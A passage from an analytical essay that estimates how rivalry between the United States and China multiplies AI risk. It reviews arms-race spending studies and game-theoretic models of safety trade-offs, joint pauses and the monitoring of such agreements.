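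That figure applies when something pushes both countries to spend more. If only one country has a new reason to arm, the effects are smaller. Collier and Hoeffler give the hypothetical example of Chile buying an extra $100 million of military aircraft, with Argentina as the only neighbour that matters. After both countries have reacted to each other, Chile spends an extra $157 million and Argentina an extra $95 million. Chile's extra spending is therefore 57% higher than it planned, but exceeds Argentina's by only $62 million.

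Domestic inertia usually predicts a budget better than other countries' spending does. Yesilyurt and Elhorst, in *Impacts of neighboring countries on military expenditures*, studied 144 countries from 1993 to 2007, measuring military spending as a share of national income. A share 1% higher in the previous year went with a share about 0.63% higher in the current year. The corresponding figure for neighbours' current spending was 0.24%. (They counted nearby countries as neighbours, and assumed that the five permanent members of the UN Security Council respond to everyone.)

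A reaction slowed by inertia can still be strong in the long run. If a country carries over 63% of last year's spending level, the remaining 37% acts like Richardson's fatigue coefficient. Dividing 0.24 by 0.37 gives a *k*/*a* of about 0.66, and including a small, statistically uncertain effect of neighbours' spending in the previous year lowers it to 0.5. These values put the effort multiplier between 2 and 3. Yesilyurt and Elhorst worked with logarithms, so the multiplier applies to percentage changes. A common push that would raise budgets by 10% if countries didn't react to each other would eventually raise them by 21% to 33%.

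Neither estimate isolates the effect of rivalry, because neighbours may face the same threat or, as Collier and Hoeffler acknowledge, may copy each other when they have no clear idea how much to spend. Military spending can also rise together among allies. *The Green Peace Dividend* (2024) finds that when American military spending unexpectedly rose by one percentage point of national income, other NATO members raised theirs by 0.1 to 0.2 points over the next four years. The paper leaves the response of America's adversaries to future research.

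Dunne and colleagues did separate rivals from other countries. In their data for 1988 to 2003, a 1% rise in spending by all the countries that affect a state's security went with a rise of 0.12% in its own military burden. Spending by rivals made almost no additional difference. They then estimated a separate response for each of 35 countries:

| Response to rivals' spending | Number of countries | Examples |
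|---|---|---|
| Positive and statistically significant | 8 | Turkey, Ethiopia, Sudan, South Africa |
| Positive but not significant | 12 | India, Greece, South Korea |
| Negative but not significant | 10 | China, Israel, Syria |
| Negative and statistically significant | 5 | Pakistan, Iran, Vietnam |

The individual results are unreliable because they rest on at most 16 years of data per country. Pakistan's negative response, for instance, seems inconsistent with the earlier evidence of a race with India. Still, the spread of results suggests that no general reaction coefficient can be applied to the United States and China.

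### What to measure for AI

To apply the model to AI, we first have to decide what *x* and *y* represent. *The Richardson theory of 'arms races'* (2009) discusses how hard it is to tell whether Richardson's theory concerns the stock of arms or the rate at which states acquire them. The same question arises for AI, where a country can have a large stock of chips but be adding few new ones, or the reverse.

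Military budgets are the easiest figures to obtain, but most of that money has nothing to do with AI, and the budgets show little sign of one country simply reacting to another's spending. *Military Expenditures and Economic Growth* (2026) compares the United States and China from 1989 to 2018. China's military spending largely followed the growth of its economy, whereas American spending depended more on strategic and political decisions.

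Whether China appears to be ahead of or behind the United States in AI can depend on whether a researcher measures investment or computing capacity. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (2024) puts private AI investment in 2023 at $67.2 billion in the United States and $7.8 billion in China. *Neglecting the Sustainability of AI is Fuelling a Global AI Arms Race* (2025) puts the American figure for 2024 at $109.1 billion, nearly 12 times China's. But *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (2025) cites a Chinese research institute's count that gives China 39% of the world's AI computing capacity and the United States 31%.

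Computing capacity is probably the best choice if we can measure it consistently, because it limits how fast developers can train and run models. It also fits the argument of *AI and the Logic of Arms Racing* (2026), a University of Chicago thesis, that the competition is mainly a "latent" arms race over chips, talent and industrial capacity. But companies buy most of the chips, so the figures reflect commercial plans as well as state rivalry. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that scholars tend not to consider AI competition as a whole an arms race, because AI has so many civilian uses.

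Nobody appears to have published an estimate of how strongly the United States and China react to each other's AI spending. The investment figures for 2023 and 2024, which omit state funding, show American spending rising by about 62% and Chinese spending by about 20%, but two years of data cannot show whether either country was reacting to the other.

The closest attempt, Shkurti Özdemir's *Artificial Intelligence 'Arms Dynamics'* (2024), is a qualitative comparison of three explanations for the two countries' military AI programmes: reaction to the rival, domestic politics and institutions, and the pull of the technology itself. She found that external threats and domestic motives both contributed but that the technology was the main driver. In Richardson's terms, that means a large *g* and a smaller *k*, and so a modest effort multiplier.

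Some of the clearest reactions have been to policy instead of spending. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes how American export controls made advanced chips harder for China to obtain from October 2022. Chinese developers turned to chips that complied with the rules, and to models and software that needed less computing power. Richardson's equations have no term for an action that makes the rival's build-up more expensive. We could treat the controls as an increase in China's fatigue coefficient, which would reduce its effort. But the controls may also have added to China's grievance and made it more determined to build its own chips, so their net effect could be to reduce its effort or to increase it.

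AI may also break the assumption that fatigue grows in proportion to the level already reached. Smith describes an argument by Brito and Intriligator that military technologies with increasing returns, where each addition is worth more than the last, can have several balance points. AI could behave like this if better systems made further AI research cheaper. Two similar countries might then settle at either a low or a high level of effort, and an agreement that moved them from the high level to the low one could have lasting benefits.

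An effort multiplier between 1 and 3 is a reasonable starting range for state rivalry in AI. The lower end applies if the two countries barely react to each other, and the upper end if they react about as strongly as neighbours react to each other's military spending in the larger estimates. The range is a guess by analogy, and the reaction could be much stronger if both governments come to believe that the leader in AI will dominate the other.

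### From effort to risk

Even if we knew exactly how much rivalry multiplies effort, we would not know how much it multiplies risk. Suppose rivalry doubles the effort that goes into AI and the baseline risk is 5%. If the hazard does not depend on effort, the risk stays at 5%, a multiplier of 1. If the hazard is proportional to effort, the risk rises to 9.75%, a multiplier of just under 2. If it rises with the square of effort, the risk becomes 18.5%, a multiplier of 3.7. The multiplier could even fall below 1 if enough of the extra effort went into safety. Richardson described his equations as "what people would do if they did not stop to think", and they contain no decision about how careful to be. To turn effort into risk, we need a separate relation between the speed of development and its danger, and that relation depends on how developers divide their resources between progress and safety.

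## How a race makes developers spend less on safety

The best-known model of how competition affects safety comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a paper from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. In the model, several teams each want to build the first powerful AI, and each team's only choice is how much safety to give up to finish sooner.

### The Armstrong-Bostrom-Shulman model

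Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, a random number equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and *μ*. Each team then picks a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster that harms everyone.

*μ* determines how much ability matters compared with risk-taking. Dropping all precautions adds 1 to a team's score, which rarely makes up for a difference in ability if *μ* is 10 but always does if *μ* is 0.5.

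A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds, where *e* is enmity. When *e* is 0, the team does not care who wins, and when *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. All teams then face the same problem and choose the same *s*, so each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*, two things change:

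- Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of a rival is worth *s* − *s*(1 − *e*) = *se*, so the team gains *εse*/*μ*.
- If it would have won anyway, its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster. This costs the team *ε*/*n*.

The teams are in equilibrium, meaning that none can do better by changing only its own choice, when the gain equals the cost. Then *se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, which gives:

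*s* = *μ*/(*en*) when *μ* is less than *en*

If *μ* is at least *en*, developers do not benefit from reducing safety, even when they start at full safety, so *s* is 1. The probability of disaster is 1 − *s*.

For two teams with *μ* = 1 and enmity 1, both teams choose a safety level of one half, and the probability of disaster is 50%. If enmity falls to 0.75, the probability falls to 33%. At 0.5, enmity times the number of teams equals *μ*, so both teams choose total safety and the probability is zero.

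### What the teams know about each other

The result changes if each team knows its own capability but not its rivals'. A strong team can take more precautions because it will probably win anyway. In equilibrium, a team with capability *x* chooses safety *x*/(1 + *e*(*n* − 1)), up to a maximum of 1. With two teams and enmity 1, each team's safety is half its capability. If *μ* is 1, the winner's capability averages two thirds, so its safety averages one third and the probability of disaster is two thirds.

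If every team's capability is public, only the gap *Δ* between the top two teams matters. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can overtake it only by lowering its own safety to just under *s* − *Δ*, which is also its expected payoff from overtaking. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*). The runner-up therefore gains nothing by overtaking as long as *s* is at most *Δ*/*e*, and the leader chooses exactly that level, or 1 if *Δ*/*e* is higher. With two teams, *μ* = 1 and enmity *e* = 1, the leader's safety equals the gap, which averages one third, so the probability of disaster is again two thirds.

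The two cases give different answers for other values. The table applies the formulas to two teams.

| What each team knows | *μ* = 1, enmity 1 | *μ* = 1, enmity 0.5 | *μ* = 4, enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 67% | 56% | 8% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 42% | 23% |

Ignorance is the safest condition in every column. When *μ* is 4, private knowledge is safer than public knowledge, because a team that knows only its own capability doesn't take risks unless it is weak, and a weak team rarely wins. With public knowledge, even two very strong teams take risks if they are close in capability.

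Halving enmity removes all the danger only if the teams know nothing about their own or each other's capabilities. The United States and China are somewhere between private and public knowledge, since outside testers can measure the AI models that companies release but not those they don't. The race model therefore implies that better relations between the two countries would reduce the risk but not eliminate it.

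### From disaster probability to multiplier

The model cannot give a risk multiplier as it stands. A lone developer in the model has no rivals, so it chooses total safety and never causes a disaster. The baseline risk is therefore zero, and calculating a multiplier would require dividing by it.

We can fix this by adding a danger that no precaution removes. Suppose it causes a disaster 10% of the time, whoever wins. This reduces every expected payoff by the same proportion, so the teams choose the same safety levels as before. The lone developer now faces a 10% risk. With no knowledge of capabilities, *μ* = 1 and enmity 1, the two-team race has a risk of 1 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 55%, 5.5 times as high.

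The 10% figure for unavoidable risk is invented, and the multiplier depends heavily on it. The multiplier would be about 50 if that risk were 1%, and about 2.2 if it were 30%.

The factor of 5.5 also compares a race with no race at all, so it includes the effect of commercial rivalry. To isolate the effect of rivalry between states, suppose two companies would compete anyway with an enmity of 0.6, and hostility between their governments raises it to 1. The risk then rises from 25% to 55%, a multiplier of 2.2. If the companies' own enmity were already 0.9, the multiplier would be only 1.1. In this model, state rivalry adds risk to the extent that it makes losing the race worse than just losing customers.

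### Luck and the loser's mistakes

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to a race between two states. A state whose score is higher by *d* wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*md*)), where *m* is the "decisiveness" of the race. A state with a lead of 0.1 wins 62% of the time if *m* is 5 and 88% if *m* is 20. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety raises the chance of winning by more than it would in a less decisive race.

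Luck also affects whether it is safer for rivals to know each other's capabilities. States that learn they are far apart in capability compete less, while states that learn they are close cut safety to get ahead. In the main example, with *μ* = 1.44 and enmity 0.9, public knowledge is riskier than private knowledge when *m* is above 6 and safer when it is below. When luck matters more, close rivals gain little from cutting safety and quickly become more careful. Under private knowledge, weak states keep taking risks because they don't know how strong their rival is.

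Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate private knowledge with the missile race of the late 1950s. The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles, and the United States built its own as fast as it could. In 1961 the United States learned that it had 40 and the Soviets only four. The example shows that a mistaken fear of being behind can make a state build weapons faster, but it is weaker evidence that such a fear makes the state less careful with each weapon.

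They expect decisiveness to be low early in a technology's development, when nobody knows which approach will work, and high when researchers are improving something that already exists. If AI progress now comes mostly from applying more computing power to known methods, decisiveness may already be high, and revealing how close the race is could make it more dangerous.

The loser's precautions can matter too, because a Chinese or American developer that is six months behind can still lose control of its own system. If the winner's and the loser's safety count equally, each state gets less of the benefit of its own precautions and takes fewer of them. In the version of the model where nobody knows any capabilities, with no luck, *μ* = 1 and enmity 1, this raises the probability of disaster from 50% to 75%. A state that minds a disaster less also makes the race more dangerous indirectly, because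 its rival responds by cutting safety as well.

### When falling behind makes a state reckless

A close race is not always the most dangerous kind. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that choose between deploying a risky technology now and waiting until they understand it better. The trailing state deploys now if enmity is high and its inferior technology still has a reasonable chance of winning. In that case, catching up lowers the risk, because the state can get the same performance more safely. If enmity is moderate or its technology is poor, the trailing state waits, and catching up raises the risk.

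*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives similar evidence from an experiment with human players. The players chose between safe and unsafe development over several rounds, and those who fell behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. But they risked far less than a government would, and they had no advisers or voters to answer to.

China's lag of about six months is therefore dangerous if Chinese leaders think an American victory would be nearly as bad as a catastrophe and believe their existing models could still win. Otherwise, the lag is safer than a tie. Stafford and colleagues warn against using their results to argue for widening or closing such gaps. They suggest that it may work better to reduce enmity, which never increases the risk in their model.

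Safety research can make a disaster more likely. In one example, with enmity at 0.3, both states always deploy their most powerful version if each attempt carries less than about a 17% risk of disaster. Between 17% and 20%, the laggard can hold back. Above 20%, the leader can wait too, and if the laggard catches up, both use a weaker but safer version. A discovery that lowered the risk per attempt from just above 20% to just below 17% could therefore raise the overall risk, because the states could respond with more dangerous deployments. If they are already deploying everything they have, any improvement in safety helps.

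### More competitors can raise or lower the risk

In the original model, when teams have no knowledge of capabilities, five teams with *μ* = 1 and enmity 1 have an 80% chance of disaster, compared with 50% for two teams. Cutting safety improves a team's chance of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has. But a team's own lack of precautions hurts it only if it wins, which happens only a fifth of the time with five teams.

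*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that more competitors mean more danger. In its model, firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) divide limited resources between speed and safety. When a fixed amount of resources is spread over more firms, the industry spends more of it on speed. Above a critical number of firms, they all keep racing even though the expected value of achieving AGI is negative. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's policy school, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

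Extra resources always make AGI arrive sooner, but their effect on safety depends on whether the number of firms is above or below that critical number. Below it, extra resources make AGI safer, because each firm can do more safety work while also moving faster. Above it, they make AGI more dangerous. A limit on computing power could therefore reduce the risk when many firms are competing but increase it when there are only a few.

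A year earlier, one of the three had reached the opposite conclusion, that having more rivals gives each developer less reason to take extra risk. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn 2025) assumes that every competitor ends up with a usable technology and that the most reckless one determines whether there is a catastrophe. A developer that takes a greater risk than everyone else therefore endangers itself whether or not it wins. With more rivals, a small extra risk is also less likely to be enough to beat them all.

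In his numerical example, a catastrophe is ten times as bad as winning is good. The table shows the probability of catastrophe in the safest equilibrium, calculated from his formula.

| How strongly a technical advantage decides the contest | Two competitors | Five competitors |
|---|---|---|
| Moderately (*α* = 3) | 6.7% | 4.5% |
| Very strongly (*α* = 30) | 42% | 32% |

The risk is highest with two competitors and lower with only one. These figures are also optimistic, because there is always another equilibrium in which everybody takes the maximum risk. If all your rivals are already doing so, holding back lowers your chance of winning without making anyone safer.

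The disagreement is about whether a losing developer's carelessness can cause a catastrophe. If only the winner's carelessness matters, more competitors make the race more dangerous, but if any developer can cause a catastrophe on its own, each has a stronger reason for restraint. The second case seems more realistic for AI, but Polborn also assumes that adding a developer does not add another independent chance of a mistake. If it does, five developers could be more dangerous than two even if each was more careful.

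Competition has more favourable effects in some commercial models. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) finds that firms invest more in safety when they compete on it, although competition also reduces the profits that pay for the investment. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that firms may deploy too early to gain a first-mover advantage, or too late because each hopes to learn from the others' experiments. These effects probably apply poorly to rival governments, because a state's enemy does not reward it for reliability the way customers may pay a firm more for a reliable product.

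It is also unclear whether state rivalry increases the number of developers. China's support for its own industry adds competitors, but a government determined to win might merge its leading companies into one national project.

### When self-interest favours a moratorium

All these models so far take the race for granted. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the research organisation RAND, ask when two countries would choose not to accelerate. The country that develops AGI first gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If either accelerates, both pay a cost *c*. A careful country facing an accelerating rival comes first with probability *x*, which is less than one half. Mutual restraint is stable if:

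*c* > (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*)

For example, if accelerating alone raises a country's chance of coming first from 50% to 75%, mutual restraint is stable once the shared harm from acceleration exceeds a quarter of the advantage of coming first. But mutual acceleration is also stable, however large the harm is, because a country that expects its rival to accelerate will suffer the harm anyway and may as well try to win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which follows the rivals' decisions over time, likewise argues that the prospect of an enormous catastrophe need not stop a race.

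A paper from May 2026 is more hopeful. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) give each of two countries a choice between pausing for maximum safety and racing towards superintelligence with a 15% risk of catastrophe. A safe victory is worth 1 and a catastrophe costs *C*. In the harshest case, a safe defeat is worth nothing. If the countries are equally capable and there is little uncertainty about the technology, their formulas give three ranges:

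- **Below about 1.6**, both countries race.
- **Between 1.6 and 8.9**, a joint pause is stable, but so is a race. Each country will pause only if it trusts the other to do the same.
- **Above 8.9**, each country prefers to pause even if the other races.

If the loser shares more of the benefits, or if there is more uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence, the first threshold drops to about 0.8. A large gap between the countries makes agreement harder. If the leader's lead is twice what a country would gain by racing, the leader pauses at any value of *C*, but the laggard races unless *C* is above 3.9.

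A country can benefit from pausing alone in this model, unlike in the RAND model, because it might still win and would then prevent the catastrophe. At equal capability, it has an 18% chance of winning. The "pause" is therefore closer to slow, perfectly safe development than to a ban. Pausing alone would be much less attractive if a real moratorium meant that a country could not win.

The 1.6 threshold also depends on the assumption that a country must either pause completely or take a 15% risk. The table shows what the same formulas give if the racing country takes a smaller risk and gains less speed.

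| Risk taken by a racing country | *C* needed for a stable joint pause | *C* needed to pause alone |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 5% | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| 1% | 3.8 | 4.2 |

Small violations are harder to deter because the first small cut in safety adds the most speed for the risk involved. If a country can cheat by as little as it likes, a joint pause is stable only when *C* is at least 4.

Converting these values of *C* to enmity makes them easier to compare with the earlier results. When a safe defeat is worth nothing, enmity equals 1/(1 + *C*), so a *C* of 1.6 corresponds to an enmity of about 0.4, and a *C* of 4 to 0.2. A government that thinks losing the race would be half as bad as a catastrophe has an enmity above 0.5 and would not keep to the pause in either case.

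Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as costly. They cite open letters from researchers, public opinion polls, the 2023 declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park, and the creation of national AI safety institutes. This evidence suggests *C* is rising, but we can't tell from it whether leaders in Washington and Beijing would put it at 1, 4 or 10.

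## Racing, slowing down and shared disaster over time

In one-shot race models, each developer decides once how careful to be. Real developers can speed up, slow down or pause, and delays give safety researchers more time to work. Models that follow a race over time can therefore estimate how much safer a slower race would be and whether rivals would keep to the slower pace.

### Three companies and a common rule

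Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three competing AI companies. The story starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company's progress and risk depend on four things:

- Compute doubles every six months. At full speed, a company uses 50% of it to develop more capable models, 5% for safety research and 45% to serve customers.
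- Capability grows faster with more research compute, but quadrupling the compute only doubles the speed. Better models also help with research, which makes it ten times as productive by the end.
- Safety knowledge, *S*, grows by about 0.086 a month when safety gets 5% of compute.
- The monthly hazard is (*h* + *k* × speed of progress) × e^(−*S*). Here *h* is the danger of having a system of a given capability in use, and *k* is the danger of building a more capable one. A year of safety research cuts the hazard at any given capability by 64%.

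A catastrophe at one company destroys all three. If no catastrophe occurs, one company wins a commercial prize worth half the industry's final value. A one-year head start multiplies a company's odds of beating a rival by 2.5. Gan compares this race with a rule that limits every company's research speed equally.

| Comparison world | Risk when all three race | Risk in the comparison world | Multiplier |
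|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule | 75% | 5.8% | 13 |
| Common rule, lower hazard | 25% | 3.8% | 6.6 |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 75% | 47% | 1.6 |
| One company slows down alone | 75% | 57% | 1.3 |

The 75% and 25% are inputs to the model. Gan took the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and Greenblatt gives the same figure for a world with almost no safety effort. The 25% is Samotsvety Forecasting's estimate of the chance of an AI takeover by 2100. The racing speed is also an input, because Gan set the strength of the contest so that racing companies would choose to spend 50% of their compute on research. The model's own results are the risks in the comparison worlds.

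Those results depend heavily on how much can be learned by waiting. The unrestricted common rule cuts research to 0.06% of compute and stretches the period from 18 months to 69. With 51 extra months of safety knowledge, the companies face about one eightieth of the hazard from a system of the same final capability. Gan set the rate of learning by assuming that a 12-month pause would cut the risk from 75% to 40%. The multiplier of 13 therefore requires safety research to keep lowering the hazard at the same rate for years after that. If safety research produced no useful knowledge, delay would only add months of exposure to dangerous systems, and even a common rule would not slow the companies down. A government that could hold its industry back for only a year should expect a multiplier closer to 1.6.

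### Why the companies race

Suppose one more month of delay by all three companies would lower the cumulative hazard by *V*. Under a common rule, the only cost of that month is that profits arrive later, which Gan puts at 0.25% of their value. The rule therefore extends the delay until *V* falls to 0.25%.

A company that waits alone lowers the cumulative hazard by only *V*/3, because the other two companies produce the rest. It loses 0.25% to the delay and another 2.5% because its chance of winning the prize falls. It therefore waits only if *V*/3 is at least 2.75%, which means *V* must be at least 8.25%, or 33 times the threshold under a common rule.

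If the prize went to a company at random, regardless of speed, the risk would fall from 75% to 12%. If companies still competed for the prize but each took into account all the harm its speed does to the industry, the risk would fall to 33%. Either change alone would remove most of the risk, because competing for the prize and ignoring harm to other companies multiply each other's effects.

A voluntary slowdown by one company achieves little. When one of the three companies adopts the 0.06% research share, the other two cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The White House Accord of September 2026 sets no limit on speed, so it would not slow any of the three in this model.

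Publishing all research immediately would slow all three companies to the pace of the common rule, because none could get ahead. But foreign developers, which Gan's model does not include, would read the same research.

All the players in this model are domestic companies, so the factor of 13 measures the harm from commercial racing. State rivalry could add to it by making a head start more valuable, for example through military contracts for the winner. The risk is 75% at Gan's baseline, but would be 49% if a head start mattered half as much and 81% if it mattered twice as much. If state rivalry doubled the value of a head start, it would therefore multiply the risk by 1.5 where commercial pressure was half the baseline, but by only 1.1 where it was already at the baseline, because companies that already race nearly as fast as they can have little room to go faster.

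### What a foreign rival adds

State rivalry could matter more by stopping governments from imposing a common rule. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) adds a foreign follower six months behind the leader. The follower advances through its own research and by learning from the leader's work, which is called diffusion. Diffusion closes about a tenth of the remaining gap each month, so it slows as the follower catches up.

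This gives a leader that stops more time than its six-month lead suggests. If the follower's own research adds *a* a month and diffusion closes a share *δ* of the gap *G*, the follower catches up after

*T* = ln(1 + *δG*/*a*)/*δ* months

Gan sets *T* at 12 months, another assumption borrowed from the AI Futures Project. This implies that diffusion initially supplies 81% of the follower's progress. A follower that kept pace entirely through its own research would catch up in six months. The share of China's progress that comes from diffusion is unknown, and how long the leader can pause depends on it.

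The follower's effect on the total risk depends on what the leading country's companies would do without it:

| Policy in the leading country | Risk with no foreign developer | Risk with a racing follower | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies race at full speed | 75% | 80% | 1.07 |
| Companies follow the best common rule | 5.8% | 57% | 9.8 |

If the follower races, the leading country can no longer use the 0.06% research share, because the follower would overtake it after about 14 months. The best constant share becomes 2.5%, and more than half of the remaining risk comes from the follower's own systems.

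These two multipliers come from the same model and the same foreign rival. In this model, China adds very little to the risk if American companies would race anyway, but a great deal if the US government would otherwise impose a strict common rule. Both multipliers compare the actual world with one that has no foreign AI programme, which is a bigger change than ending hostility between the US and Chinese governments.

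Some domestic safety rules can increase global risk when a foreign rival is racing. A cap on the monthly hazard lowers the risk posed by the leader's own systems from 75% to 65%, but raises the global risk from 80% to 97%. The cap slows the leader most near the end, when systems are most dangerous, which gives the follower time to reach the same dangerous level.

### Pausing together

If both countries pause, the follower loses its chance to catch up. In Gan's model, both stop developing more capable systems during a pause but continue their safety research.

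| Policy | Global risk | Risk from racing divided by this risk |
|---|---|---|
| Both countries race | 80% | 1 |
| Leader alone pauses for 12 months | 29% | 2.8 |
| Both pause for 12 months | 27% | 3.0 |
| Both pause for 24 months | 7% | 12 |
| Both pause for 36 months | 2.3% | 35 |

For the first year, a joint pause is hardly safer than a pause by the leader alone, but it can last longer. The 12-month pause reduces the risk more than the 12-month delay in the model of the three companies, partly because the leader moves its idle research compute to safety work.

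The large multipliers depend on the assumption that the danger ends everywhere once the first country finishes, perhaps because it uses its AI to stop dangerous projects elsewhere. If the follower instead continues to the end with its weaker safety programme, the risk is 99% with a race and 79% with a 24-month joint pause, so the multiplier falls from 12 to 1.25. If only the leader pauses, for 12 months, the risk falls from 99% to 94%.

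A joint pause also becomes harder to maintain over time. Both countries keep adding chips, so a country that cheats later can advance faster. The time the follower would need to catch up falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two, even though the visible gap stays the same.

Gan works out how much monitoring this requires. A country gets 2.5 if both keep the pause, 3.2 if it cheats successfully and 1.0 if the pause collapses into a race. If inspectors make *m* discoveries a month on average, they catch a cheat within *w* months with probability 1 − e^(−*mw*). Cheating does not pay if:

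*m* ≥ ln[(3.2 − 1.0)/(2.5 − 1.0)]/*w* = 0.383/*w*

Monitoring costs each country 27*m*, and neither will accept a cost above the 1.5 it gains from the agreement, so *m* can be at most 0.056. Both conditions hold only while *w* is at least 6.9 months, and the follower's catch-up time drops below that after 18.9 months of the pause. Halving the cost of monitoring lets the agreement last at least 31.8 months, while doubling it prevents the agreement from starting. These payoffs and costs are invented, so the durations are useful mainly for showing which factors matter.

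Two similar countries find it harder to agree. A follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, too fast for an agreement at the original monitoring cost. A closer race between China and the United States would also leave each less time to react to cheating, which counts against the idea that it would make them more willing to cooperate.

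Extreme danger can undermine the agreement too. If a race from the start of the pause carries an 80% risk, the leader would rather stay paused than restart, even after discovering cheating, so its threat to restart is not credible. In Gan's calculation, the threat becomes credible only after about six months of safety research, and the agreement is possible from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

### How visible danger limits a race

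In Gan's model, each company chooses one research share and keeps to it. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any moment and respond to each other. Fudenberg and Koh think the results may also apply to the United States and China.

In their model, safety research advances at a fixed fraction *g* of the firms' top speed. A disaster can happen only when the more advanced firm has moved beyond what safety research can handle. It then has hazard *λ* and ends both firms' profits. "Racing" means moving at top speed, and "pacing" means advancing only as fast as safety research. A firm's profits grow at rate *α* when it races and shrink at rate *β* when its rival does.

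In the simplest version, *λ* is constant once the firms are beyond the safe level. If both race, their profits grow at *α* − *β*, but the hazard threatens to end them. If both pace, profits grow at only *g*(*α* − *β*), without danger. Pacing together is therefore at least as good as racing together if:

*λ* ≥ (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*)

Suppose a firm is slightly ahead of a rival that always races. If the leader slows to the pace of safety research, it gives up profit growth of (1 − *g*)*α* but avoids the hazard until its rival catches up. The leader gains from slowing down if *λ* is greater than (1 − *g*)*α*.

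Below the first threshold, only racing is stable. Between the two thresholds, racing and pacing are both stable, and each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Above the second, only pacing is stable.

However, firms may hide their capabilities. They use new models internally before releasing them, and a firm that cheats can build a lead during that time. The next table applies Fudenberg and Koh's formulas to invented values: *α* is 40% a year, *β* is 30%, *g* is one half and firms discount future profits at 15% a year. The last column gives the longest delay between developing a model and revealing it that still allows both firms to pace.

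| Hazard per year when racing | Stable when capabilities are visible | Longest delay that allows pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | Racing | None |
| 6% | Racing or pacing | 8 months |
| 10% | Racing or pacing | 3.3 years |
| 15% | Racing or pacing | 8.1 years |
| Above 20% | Pacing | Any |

Greater danger makes pacing easier to sustain, even with more secrecy. At a hazard of 6%, an eight-month delay before rivals find out is enough to make cheating worthwhile. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing outside evaluators inside companies so that rivals learn about internal progress sooner.

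The model also shows why state rivalry could matter a great deal at one level of danger and not at all at another. Suppose there is a 10% background risk that pacing doesn't remove. At a hazard of 10% a year, if hostility makes two powers race for ten years when they would otherwise have paced, the risk rises from 10% to 67%, a multiplier of 6.7. At 4% a year they would race even without hostility, and at 25% they would pace even with it, so the multiplier is 1 in both cases.

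Even at the low end of the range, a hazard of 4% a year adds up to a 55% chance of disaster over 20 years. The firms still race because they weigh that danger only against their own profits. A government that also counted its citizens' lives would slow down at a lower hazard.

When capabilities are visible, pacing is stable at lower levels of danger if each side's progress hurts the other more (a higher *β*), because racing together becomes less rewarding. The second threshold stays the same. Enmity has the opposite effect in the one-shot models, where the players cannot respond to each other's restraint. But state rivalry probably also raises the value of being ahead (*α*), and a higher *α* pushes both thresholds up.

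Pacing does not require both sides to slow down at the same time. In the equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh describe, a firm that is behind races until it catches up, while the leader may wait for it. The follower's speed adds no danger as long as the leader stays at the safe level.

The danger limits racing only if the players recognise it. With the values in the table, two governments that believe the hazard is 3% a year will race even if it is really 30%.

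### Stopping when each side doubts the other

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that advance at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. The danger comes only from building more advanced technology, so it ends when both have stopped. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, they never race past the point where the hazard equals the rate at which further progress would raise a firm's profits while its rival stood still. At that point, a firm can stop knowing that its rival will see this and stop too.

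Competition can still make the firms stop much too late. In one of the paper's examples, the value of a firm's technology grows by 30% a year, and the hazard starts at 20% a year and rises exponentially at a rate of 40% a year. If market shares are fixed, both firms stop after one year, with a 22% chance of disaster. If a one-year lead would instead give a firm 73% of the market, the more advanced firm stops after 1.9 to 3.5 years, with a 44% to 78% chance of disaster. Competition for market share therefore multiplies the risk by 2 to 3.5, even when both firms have perfect information and understand the danger.

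If a firm finds out only after a delay that its rival has stopped, both may race forever. In one example where racing leads to disaster after one year on average, endless racing is stable only if detection takes more than 15 years on average. Slow detection alone is therefore not much of a threat when the danger is that high.

Distrust does more damage. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that each firm might be a type that never stops, whatever happens. With the same hazard and an average detection delay of two years, their formulas give these results:

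- If each firm puts the chance that its rival is willing to stop below about 9%, both race until disaster.
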